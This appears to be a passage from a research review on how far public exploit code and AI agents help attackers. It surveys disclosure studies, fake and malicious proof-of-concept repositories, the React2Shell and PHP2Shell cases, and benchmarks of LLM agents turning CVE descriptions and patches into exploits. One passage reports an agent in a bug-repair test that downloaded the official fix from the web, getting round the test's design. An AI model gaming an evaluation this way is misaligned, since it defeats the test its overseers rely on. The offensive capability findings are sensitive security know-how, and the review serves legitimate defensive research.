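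Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. They compared flaws that finders disclosed publicly at once with flaws that finders held back. Immediate disclosure made attacks spread sooner and reach slightly more of the potential targets, but it slightly reduced the total volume of attacks. Their 2015 paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, also found earlier and wider attacks, with no change in total volume. Disclosure also alerts defenders, which plausibly explains why total volume did not rise. Both papers concern news of a flaw rather than working code, and the flaws that finders disclose at once may differ from those they hold back, so the results are only indirect evidence about exploit code.

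In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws, looking back to see which warning signs each had. Choosing flaws to fix by their high severity scores was no better than choosing at random. A public proof of concept was a much better sign of exploitation, and an exploit for sale on the black market was the best. Comparing similar flaws removes some of the problem of shared popularity. Some remains because sellers stock what their customers want, and a researcher may write a proof of concept because attacks have begun.

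A 2020 study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, found that attackers had a 47-day advantage on average when exploit code came out before the patch. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that exploitation came 98 days earlier on average in such cases. When the patch came first, defenders held the advantage most of the time, according to Kenna Security. These differences are big, but they compare early code with late code, not with no code at all. The 2020 result is also partly circular because, according to Duo, the study counted attackers' own code as exploit code, along with published proofs of concept and tests for defenders. If a criminal writes an exploit and uses it before the patch, that case counts by definition as both early code and an early attack.

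The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw, and it includes public exploit code as a factor. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature of a flaw to get the logarithm of the odds of exploitation. Published exploit code had a weight of 1.50, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. A weaponised exploit, such as a Metasploit module, had a weight of 2.00, which multiplies them by about 7.4. A flaw that would otherwise have a 1% chance of exploitation has about a 4% chance with published code, or about 7% with a weaponised exploit.

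Microsoft as the software's maker had a weight of 2.44, more than either weight for exploit code. Knowing the maker doesn't give anyone an exploit, but the weight is large because many people run Microsoft's software and attackers prefer large numbers of targets. The weights for exploit code may partly reflect the same preference. They are useful for deciding what to patch, which is the purpose of EPSS, but they don't measure how many attacks would stop if the code were removed. Later versions of EPSS use more complicated models without one fixed weight per feature, so they are even harder to interpret that way.

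None of this work shows that published code led attackers to exploit a flaw they would otherwise have ignored. The evidence is stronger that attacks come sooner when code is published, which matters most for organisations that patch slowly.

### What packaging adds

Metasploit is evidence that code can add capability without being new. A typical module exploits a flaw that is already public, often with public exploit code. The module doesn't make the flaw more exploitable in principle, but it lets more people exploit it, because someone who could never repair the original exploit code can run the module.

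Professional testers use Metasploit because it saves them work, and criminals have the same reason to use it. If turning a rough proof of concept into a Metasploit module adds capability, an agent that did this on request would add capability too. Such an agent would be most useful for the thousands of flaws that had public exploit code but no module in 2025.

When a flaw already has an excellent Metasploit module, an agent that runs the module deserves credit only for the rest of the attack, such as finding targets or deciding what to do after breaking in. Experiments that test agents on flaws with good modules should therefore compare the agents with a person running the same module.

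### The exploit that GitHub removed

A 2021 dispute over GitHub's removal of an exploit was partly about this gap between rough code and a usable exploit. Microsoft patched the ProxyLogon flaws in its Exchange mail server on 2 March. On 10 March a security researcher posted a proof of concept on GitHub, which took it down within hours. Some researchers objected that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had removed an exploit for its own product while leaving up exploits for other companies' products. Others thought eight days was too little time for mail server owners to patch, and that the researcher could have waited.

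Security researcher Marcus Hutchins reported that the file had a couple of bugs and that he got it working on a test machine after some fixes. Removing the file made little difference to someone with his skills who already had a copy. Removal could have slowed a low-skilled attacker, but the bugs were already doing that. Meanwhile, the antivirus company ESET had counted at least ten hacking groups exploiting the flaws it targeted without using the file.

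GitHub asked for comments on a draft of its new policy in April and published the final version in June. We can't tell from this episode whether removing exploit code prevents attacks, because the attacks were already widespread and copies of the code continued to circulate. But the episode does suggest how an agent would change the trade-off. Buggy code is less dangerous to leave online if few people can fix it, and an agent that fixes it in minutes removes that protection.

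### Broken, fake and booby-trapped code

People who download exploits often find that they don't work. Mu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, had security analysts try to reproduce 368 reported flaws, mostly using the instructions and code that came with the reports. The analysts reproduced at most 44% of the flaws from any single source, and about 55% when they pooled everything they could find online. The reports often left out details such as the right software version or how to set it up. With debugging and guesswork, the analysts eventually reproduced about 96%. The project took 3,600 hours, or roughly ten hours per flaw.

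Experts could fix most of the failures through patient trial and error, which is the kind of work an agent does. But reproducing a flaw on a test machine falls far short of breaking into someone else's machine, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often a repaired exploit works in an attack.

AI has since increased the amount of public exploit code and lowered its quality. VulnCheck's researchers review exploit code from GitHub by hand. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they accept about 45% of it in 2026, down from about 51% over the previous couple of years. Most of what they reject contains no exploit, only empty placeholders, programs that check for a flaw, or long AI-written summaries. Fake AI-written code is the second most common reason for rejection. In one case, someone published a valid proof of concept the day after a flaw's disclosure, and imitations followed.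 One imitation looked convincing at a glance but could not have worked because it skipped the encryption needed to reach the flaw.

Some exploit repositories contain malicious code aimed at the people who download it. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) examined 20,423 unique GitHub repositories and judged 508 of them, or 2.5%, likely to be malicious. In 2022, the same group had put the figure at about 10% of 47,313 repositories. Duplicates may explain part of the difference, since the later paper removed duplicates and irrelevant material from its 2022 collection, reducing it from 48,700 repositories to 9,392. Peterson describes a malicious repository that contained a copy of VulnCheck's scanner for a flaw, with added code to download and run a malicious program.

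Fake exploits fool professionals too. El Yadmani and colleagues cite an experiment in which a researcher posted a decoy exploit and remarkably many people ran it without checking. They note that Exploit-DB vets its entries and GitHub doesn't, so an attacker could avoid many of the bad exploits by using only Exploit-DB and Metasploit, but would have far fewer to choose from.

React2Shell shows how long faulty public exploit code delays attackers when a flaw is easy to exploit. After the flaw's disclosure on 3 December 2025, much of the first public code worked only on websites deliberately set up to be insecure, but attackers tried it anyway. *China-nexus cyber threat groups rapidly exploit React2Shell vulnerability* (Amazon, 2025) describes one unidentified attacker who debugged on live targets, where defenders could watch, sending 116 requests over 52 minutes and changing the approach as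 attempts failed.

According to Condon and colleagues, working exploit code was public within days, and attacks were then easy to develop. By late January 2026, VulnCheck's decoy machines had recorded more than 26,000 attempts to exploit the flaw. State-backed groups, ransomware gangs and botnets (networks of hijacked machines) all exploited it. The fake exploits probably wasted some attackers' time in the first day or two and hardly mattered after that.

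### Two PHP flaws in October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind some 70% of websites. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but they couldn't exploit them, so the bugs stayed in the code. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the security firm Calif built working exploits for them in 2026 with help from AI. After months of quiet coordination with the largest web hosts, PHP's maintainers released patches on 21 October for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell.

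Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by attackers to use them, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

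Security experts gave much the same account in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck called many of the proofs of concept "garbage and nonfunctional". The better ones worked only in laboratory conditions because they couldn't handle the unpredictable memory layout that protects ordinary servers. McIntyre's team found a way past this protection, though he said doing so was far from trivial, and they knew of no other public or commercial exploit that did the same.

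Confirmed successes came slowly. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October one researcher had recorded 35 on decoy servers that he had deliberately set up to favour the attacker. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed 209,276 attempts on the company's sensors by 28 October and two confirmed successes, both by the same attacker. That is about one success per 100,000 attempts, but this rate isn't a fair measure of the code because even a perfect exploit fails against a sensor that doesn't have the flaw.

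The same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government. Amazon had also seen signs of exploitation before the patches came out, which Whittaker takes to mean that some highly skilled attackers had a head start. So skilled attackers probably got in while most attackers who relied on the free code failed.

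Whittaker attributes this to the months of secrecy and the difficulty of the flaws, though it could also be read as evidence that bad code protects targets. The contrast with React2Shell supports the point about difficulty. React2Shell and the pair of flaws both attracted many fakes, but React2Shell was easy to exploit and soon had hundreds of valid exploits. The pair was hard to exploit and had almost none in its first week, so there were few working exploits for the fakes to hide.

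The PHP case also shows that in late 2026, having an agent wasn't enough to turn the public fragments into a reliable exploit within a few days. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr described "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", meaning that people everywhere were paying for AI models to work on it. After nearly a week, he said, nobody was exploiting the flaws reliably and indiscriminately. Some teams could evidently solve the problem, though. Another company, Trail of Bits, said it had an exploit that worked on ordinary servers, but it kept the code private.

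### Who benefits from the noise

Suppose that twenty files on GitHub claim to exploit Shelfwren, the invented library program, and three of them work. A teenager who tries one at random has a 15% chance of picking a working exploit, and trying three raises the chance to about 40%. An agent that tests all twenty on a private copy of the program will find the three that work, and so will a professional, given an afternoon. The files that don't work are a real obstacle only to people who can't or won't test code. An agent could make a big difference to them, but it would only save the professional an afternoon of testing.

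If none of the twenty files works, as was nearly the case with PHP, testing them at least keeps the attacker from wasting more time on them. But the agent still has to repair one of the files or write a new exploit. How much it adds then depends on how good it is at developing exploits, since sorting working files from broken ones hardly helps.

Test results are also reliable only if the test copy matches how people actually run the software. Some of the early React2Shell code and much of the PHP code worked only on systems set up to let it. An agent that sets up its test copy the same way could accept an exploit that fails on every real server. Anyone can build a realistic copy of an open-source program, and eight of the ten flaws with the most public exploits in 2025 were in open-source projects, according to Condon and colleagues. Copying an expensive firewall is harder. An attacker who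 has no copy can let the agent experiment on the real target, as the React2Shell attacker did for 52 minutes, but that gives the owner a chance to notice.

The noise in exploit repositories also makes work for defenders. Peterson warns that many commercial security products take in GitHub exploits without checking them, so a fake can make a flaw look more urgent than it is. A defender with thousands of unpatched flaws may have to sort through all the false alarms, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. An AI agent could separate working exploits from the rest for either of them.

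Any protection from the hundreds of bad exploits is also likely to end suddenly, because anyone can copy a working exploit once it is public, and people soon learn which file to use. A single reliable exploit published in the week of 22 October would have ended it. Hutchins told Greig that someone had already built a scanner that finds vulnerable PHP servers remotely, and that several attackers probably had lists of targets ready. On 22 October, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions and about one million were running a fixed one.

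## Experiments that vary what an agent can look up

In the PHP case, attackers had both AI agents and hundreds of free exploits, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the agent the same and change what it can look up. Several groups have done this since 2024, though few compared the agent's performance with and without an actual exploit.

### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

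In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 published flaws in open-source software, mostly websites and website plug-ins, and set up vulnerable copies on isolated machines. Their agent was 91 lines of code that connected a language model to a terminal, a web browser, a web search tool and a few other programs. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five runs when it used OpenAI's GPT-4 and was given the CVE description. Single runs succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none of the flaws, and neither did ZAP and Metasploit, which the researchers used as automatic scanners.

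The researchers then withheld the description, and GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. They concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them.

The gap between 87% and 7% measures the value of the description, which identifies the flaw to look for, gives some information about how it works, and provides terms for a web search. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each of these.

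The difficulty of finding the flaw can't fully explain why GPT-4 did worse without the description. It still identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases. If identifying the flaw had been the only difficulty, it should have exploited about 87% of those five, or roughly four, but it exploited only one. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the description also helped with the exploiting. Without the description, the agent may also have given up too easily, since it typically picked one kind of attack and tried variations on it instead of going back to try another kind.

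The 7% also isn't a baseline for attackers who use public exploits, because someone who downloads an n-day exploit usually knows which flaw it targets. An agent that has to find the flaw itself has a task closer to hunting for zero-days.

### Rohlf's objection

Within weeks, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argued in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that the agent might not have devised its exploits. He reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. All were linked from the flaws' entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue that adds technical details to CVE entries, and the NVD link was often the first search result. Since the agent could search the web, Rohlf thought it had probably found and used these exploits. He also gave GPT-4 a CVE description without letting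 it search, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included.

Retrieval can't easily explain every success. The agent exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so the agent exploited at least two for which he found none. Those flaws may still have had detailed write-ups online. Fang and colleagues didn't publish records of what the agent did, and they withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request, so outsiders can't check which pages it read.

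One reply to Rohlf is that finding, adapting and running public code is the skill that matters. A data theft does the victim the same harm whether the thief's agent wrote the exploit or downloaded it. The nine other models could draw on the same public web and failed every time, so the existence of the code wasn't enough. Rohlf partly agrees. He calls the result a legitimate demonstration of GPT-4's value in automation but objects to describing it as a new ability to hack.

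But Rohlf also warns against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI", and the reply doesn't address that. If an exploit is a few lines long and works as published, a person could probably run it too. Fang and colleagues tested no people, so they can't say how many of the 15 flaws a person with a search engine would have exploited. The scanners' 0% success rate is a poor substitute for that test, because the scanners weren't looking up exploits on the web and the researchers couldn't run the scanners on several of the flaws.

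The cost comparison has a similar problem. Fang and colleagues estimated that the agent cost $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for an expert who charges $50 an hour and takes 30 minutes. An expert who used the public exploit might be much faster, and would have cost less than the agent if the work took less than about 11 minutes.

### The missing test

Rohlf proposed a better test, which is to give the model the CVE description and no way to search. The original experiment left out that condition:

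| | Web search on | Web search off |
|---|---|---|
| Description given | 87% | Not tested |
| Description withheld | 7% | Not tested |

If GPT-4 had still exploited 80% of the flaws with the description but no search, it would have been devising or remembering most of its exploits. A drop to 20% would have meant that most of its success depended on what it found online. Memory was a smaller concern than in many tests because 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those 11.

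Another useful condition would be to give the agent the public exploit with search turned off. If the agent then did as well as it did with search, searching would have helped by getting it the code. If it did worse, it must have been getting something else from the web, such as instructions for setting up the target software.

Search is hard to turn off completely. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to repair an old bug by itself. After reading the bug report, it made four web requests in a row, the last of which downloaded the official fix, and its repair then passed the tests. The paper recommends disabling web tools when testing agents on old bugs, but warns that an agent with a command line can still download files in other ways. This was a test of repair, but an agent looking for an exploit could download one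 in the same way, especially when the NVD entry links to it.

### Supplying information in steps

Researchers can avoid the problem of leaky web access by choosing the information themselves and putting it in the prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, did this with 17 models and 68 flaws. Of the flaws, 46 allowed remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run programs on the target from elsewhere. The other 22 were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder that a server is meant to share. For each flaw, the models had to write a complete exploit from one of six sets of information:

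1. the CVE description
2. the description and the CVE ID
3. both of these and the NVD entry
4. the description, the ID and a GitHub security advisory, without the NVD entry
5. the description, the ID, the NVD entry and the advisory
6. everything in set 5 and related material from GitHub

GPT-5.2 scored each exploit out of 26 under eight headings by comparing it with a human-written exploit from Exploit-DB, but nobody ran the exploits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can be biased and inconsistent, and recommend running the code as the main check in future work. GPT-5.2 was also one of the 17 systems tested, and it ranked second on both kinds of flaw. Seven of the 26 points are for avoiding damage to the test machine, guarding against accidental misuse and documenting the code, none of which an attacker needs.

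All the models did better with more information. Adding the NVD entry to the description and CVE ID raised scores substantially, and then adding the advisories and GitHub material raised them much less. The CVE ID is probably far more useful to an agent that can search, because the agent can use it to find the exploit rather than only to recall what it learned in training.

With the fifth set of information, some of the average scores were:

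| Model | Remote code execution | Path traversal |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.96 | 18.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.12 | 16.84 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 14.54 | 15.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.37 | 14.25 |
| GPT-4o | 7.09 | 12.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58 | 13.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 9.38 | 10.18 |
| GPT-5 | 4.10 | 7.64 |

GPT-5's low scores probably reflect its unwillingness more than a lack of ability. In early trials, it refused over 82% of requests for exploits. More than half of its points for remote code execution came from the only scoring category in which the judge could award points to an answer without an exploit.

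Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, on more than 4,500 flaws paired with Exploit-DB exploits that another model had cleaned up. None of the test flaws were among them. The score for remote code execution rose by 43%, while the score for path traversal fell by 25%. The average gain across all 68 test flaws was only about 9%. About two-fifths of the improvement on remote code execution came from the headings that don't matter to attackers. Fine-tuning lets a model learn from a public archive in advance instead of looking up exploits during an attack, but on this evidence it helps attackers only modestly and unevenly.

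### What the scores can say about retrieval

Retrieval's contribution is the agent's success rate with public exploit code minus its success rate without it, or p11 − p10 in the two-by-two comparison. Chen and colleagues' scores don't give either rate, because they measure quality in points rather than how often an exploit works, and because the models worked from a single prompt instead of running tools as an agent would. The exploit from Exploit-DB was the answer key and never part of the prompt. The GitHub material in the sixth set might occasionally have included an exploit, but otherwise the models worked without public exploit code in all six sets. The experiment therefore can't estimate p11, and because it had no human participants, it can't estimate p00 or p01 either.

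No answer can score more than 26, so a public exploit could have raised o3's average for remote code execution by at most 9 points and Qwen3-8B's by at most 19. For path traversal, the limits were 7 points for o3 and 12 for Qwen3-8B. The actual gains could be anywhere below these limits, and even a few points might separate an exploit that works from one that doesn't.

An earlier experiment with a similar design did check whether the exploits worked. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, spent over 600 hours building working copies of software with 100 known web flaws. They then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for exploits, again without supplying any public ones:

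| Information supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and source code of the patched files | 21% | 34% |

The 8% success rate with descriptions alone is the closest result to the condition missing from the 2024 experiment, and it fits Rohlf's suspicion that descriptions usually leave out too much. But subtracting it from 87% would be misleading, because the flaws and models were different, and Zhao and colleagues' models could not yet try an exploit and revise it. When the researchers added more of the relevant code, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and feedback from failed attempts, success rose to 68% for GPT-4o and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. So a low score without a public exploit may be partly due to the test allowing only one try.

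Numbers from other papers can't reliably fill the empty cells, because their tests differ in much the same ways. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* and found that their evaluation methods were often not comparable. To measure how much retrieval contributes, researchers need to test the same agent on the same flaws with and without the code.

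### Taking away the agent's library

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, came closer to this. They tested agentic offensive frameworks on 22 practice targets, each with a hidden string of text that the agent had to find to prove it had broken in. Six of the frameworks had a "knowledge base", a stored collection of attack notes and code. Peng and colleagues ran these six with and without their knowledge bases, using the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and trying each target twice. Harder targets earned more points:

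| Framework | With knowledge base | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 71 |
| CyberStrike | 55 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |

Four of the six agents did better without the knowledge base, and the average score rose from 65.5 to 68.7. With only two tries per target, some of these differences are probably luck. But records of the runs suggest two reasons why the knowledge base helped so little. First, the agents often didn't consult it. LuaN1ao made a complete search in only half of its runs, and Cruiser in about a fifth. Second, when agents did look something up, it could mislead them. Cruiser's knowledge base contained example passwords, and the agent stuck to them so closely that it couldn't get past simple login pages. Without the examples, it worked out the right password by itself.

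Four of the six knowledge bases consisted mainly of payloads, and what the agents retrieved often didn't fit the target. Retrieval helped much more when the knowledge base held an exploit for the exact flaw. One target ran a version of the Apache web server with a well-known flaw from 2021. CTFSOLVER had a proof of concept for that flaw in its knowledge base, ran it automatically and succeeded both times. When Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge base, CTFSOLVER failed both times. The other 14 systems succeeded in six of 28 runs (21%), and Peng and colleagues attributed those successes to luck.

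For this one flaw and framework, p11 − p10 was 100 percentage points, based on four runs. If the other systems' 21% is a better guide to how an agent does without the code, the difference was 79 points. Both figures are close to the best case for retrieval, because the right exploit was already in the library and the framework was built to run it automatically. An agent searching GitHub would first have to find a file that works.

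The failures on the Apache target also show where the stored exploit helped. In 17 of the 30 runs, the agent identified the flaw, and so knew what to look up, but couldn't write a working attack. A stored exploit would have supplied one. The agent failed to connect the Apache version to the flaw in only five runs.

Even with good information, agents need to be able to try things and correct their mistakes. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) tested CVE-GENIE, a team of agents that reproduces published flaws, on 15 CVEs. The complete system reproduced all 15. It reproduced nine when the agents received raw text about each flaw instead of organised information, and five when they had the organised information but could not revise their work after a failure.

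*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) also found a gap between running exploit code and triggering the flaw. Its three best agents, tested on 80 real web flaws, handled simple software libraries well but consistently failed on services with several connected parts and logins. This supports the reply to Rohlf that using an exploit is itself a skill, at least when the target is complicated. The finding is weaker evidence for that reply when an exploit is a few lines long and works as published.

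### Whether better models need retrieval less

For a given flaw, retrieval probably helps most when a model can use an exploit but can't write one. The nine weaker models in the 2024 experiment couldn't exploit any of the flaws, even with web search. In Zhao and colleagues' test, both models scored 8% with the description alone, but adding the patch and source code raised GPT-4o's score by 13 percentage points and that of DeepSeek-R1, the better model, by 26. Retrieval may therefore help more as models improve, and help less only once they can do without the exploit code.

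There are signs that the benefit of public exploit code has started to shrink for some flaws. Peng and colleagues replaced the model in XBow-Comp and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the Apache flaw more reliably than DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Public exploit code adds less to a model that can build its own exploits. But none of these studies ran several generations of models on the same flaws with and without public code, so the rise and fall in its benefit is inferred from different experiments.

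The evidence from the Apache flaw is hard to interpret because the flaw has been public since 2021, and the stronger models may simply have retained more about it from training. Peng and colleagues argue that better models can't fully solve the problem, because new flaws keep appearing after a model's training ends. They recommend maintaining an up-to-date library of exploits. Their argument is strong for models that rely on memorized information, but weaker for models that can work out a new exploit from a patch.

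Retrieval also adds more when the flaw is harder to exploit. Someone with a 2026 agent might gain almost nothing from downloading an exploit for an easy flaw in a website plug-in, but a working exploit on GitHub would have helped greatly with the much harder PHP flaws of October 2026.

Even an agent that can write its own exploit may save money by downloading one. Chen and colleagues cite a project in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on hundreds of runs to get two working Firefox exploits. If both had been public, an agent could have downloaded them for almost nothing. An experiment that counts only successes would show no benefit from retrieval if the agent succeeded either way, even though an attacker with a small budget might be able to afford only the downloaded exploit.

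## Exploits built from patches when no public exploit exists

About three-quarters of the vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE IDs had no public exploit code or details by the end of that year. Many had a patch, though, and anyone who can work out the flaw from its patch can try to write an exploit. Few people had the skill to do this for well-defended software. In tests from 2026, AI agents did it, often cheaply, although a crash was enough to succeed in some tests, while in others the agent had to take control of the software.

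### What a patch gives away

Suppose the librarian who found the flaw in Shelfwren, the invented library program, never published exploit code. An attacker can still compare version 4.3 with version 4.2. The two are nearly identical, except that the search box in 4.3 rejects searches of a certain form. From this, the attacker learns where the flaw is and roughly what kind of search triggers it in 4.2. The comparison is easy for open-source programs, whose developers publish each change, often with a note explaining it. It takes more work when the developer releases only the finished program.

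Open-source developers often publish the fix well before they announce the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVEs with patches on GitHub and found that 97.1% had a fix before public disclosure. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147. These were about 7% of all CVEs, so the figures may not hold for other software. Linux users face a further delay because each distributor has to copy the fix into its own version. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year.

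A patch usually doesn't show how to trigger the flaw it fixes. Developers could include a test that does, but Tran and colleagues found no test files in 70% of the patches. They describe a flaw that lets someone freeze a program by giving it specially constructed text. An AI system worked out the type of flaw from the patch, but its first attempts each missed something a working exploit needed: one text lacked the right characters, another attempt left out a function the program needed, and a third text was too short.

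Browsers and operating systems are much harder targets, because an attacker who triggers a flaw still has to get past several layers of defence. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a given flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, even if the flaw is already patched. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) estimates that before language models, a team of four needed six to nine months to build a complete attack on Chrome. In August 2026, the security company XBOW built one in six days with AI agents. Both times are for attacks that combine several flaws, so exploiting a single patched flaw should take less work.

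When only the patch is public, an attacker without an agent has to write an exploit, buy one or wait for somebody to publish one, and a low-skilled attacker can't write one. The argument that agents add little risk assumes that exploit code is already public, so it doesn't apply in this case.

### Triggering the flaw

Pu and colleagues tested an agent on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Researchers had already shown that all of them were exploitable. The agent got the patch and an unpatched copy of the system to experiment on, but no internet access. Using GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it triggered the flaw and crashed the system in 56 cases. Including failures, the average was about $4 and 19 minutes per flaw. Repeated attempts raised the total to 64.

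The agent was probably not just remembering published exploits. It triggered 22 of the 42 flaws patched after the model's training data ended (52%) and 34 of the 58 patched earlier (59%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. It triggered only 7 of the 24 flaws that depend on the precise timing of several operations, compared with 49 of the other 76.

Vague patch notes offer only limited protection. The agent succeeded on 6 of 13 flaws whose notes didn't mention a problem, and on 6 of 8 whose notes explained how to trigger it. These samples are small, but an agent that often succeeds without an explanation must be getting a lot from the code itself.

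Better models also require less elaborate setups. Tran and colleagues tested 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, which are components that programmers reuse in websites and other software. With simple prompting, GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, produced a working proof of concept for 19.5% of them. An elaborate method that learned from failed attempts raised this to 58.4%. A newer model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reached 77.9% with simple prompting and 85.3% with the same method. No setup cost more than about 25 cents per flaw on average.

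The danger of a proof of concept depends on the kind of flaw. Lee and Brumley point out that exploiting a flaw in a web application is essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the database or doesn't. Triggering such a flaw may be most of the attack. A proof of concept that only crashes a browser or a kernel disrupts the user but doesn't let the attacker steal anything.

### Taking control

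Lee and Brumley built their benchmark to measure how far models get beyond a crash. They gave nine models 41 known V8 flaws, each with the source code, a short description and the patch, but no exploit. The benchmark has 16 steps grouped into five levels, from Level 5, the easiest, to Level 1, the hardest:

- **Level 5:** run the part of V8 that the patch changed.
- **Level 4:** trigger the flaw, for example by crashing the old version with a file that the fixed version handles safely.
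- **Level 3:** read or change memory in a controlled way inside V8's sandbox, which is meant to contain the damage from such flaws.
- **Level 2:** defeat the sandbox by locating, reading or changing memory outside it.
- **Level 1:** take over what V8 does next, and finally run code of the attacker's choosing.

Each model had three attempts per flaw and up to 300 turns per attempt. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model got that far in at least one attempt:

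| Model | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
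| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

GPT-5.5 caused about three-quarters as many crashes as Mythos Preview, but it turned none of them into full exploits, while Mythos Preview did so for about half of the flaws it triggered. GPT-5.5 did build one full exploit when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, at a cost of $17.80. With occasional hints from the test software, Mythos Preview completed an average of 9.90 of the 16 steps and GPT-5.5 completed 5.51, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Mythos Preview was not publicly available when Lee and Brumley tested it.

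*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares a full score to taking over a browser tab, after which an attacker would usually need another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The exploits had to work on only one known version of V8. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on other versions, escape detection or keep the attacker's access, and they warn against treating the scores as success rates for real attacks.

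The V8 flaws were also old enough for write-ups to exist, so the models may have learned useful techniques from them. In one case, though, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex.

Another benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026), gives agents a proof of concept (an input that already triggers the flaw) and asks them to turn it into an exploit. It covers 898 flaws, including 193 in the Linux kernel. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) within two hours, with some security defences turned off. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15.

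These scores date from May 2026 and understate what the best models can do now. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased model built by October. One ran the attacker's code on Linux without the victim clicking on anything. The model was finding new vulnerabilities, which is generally harder than starting from patches.

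### What a downloadable model can do

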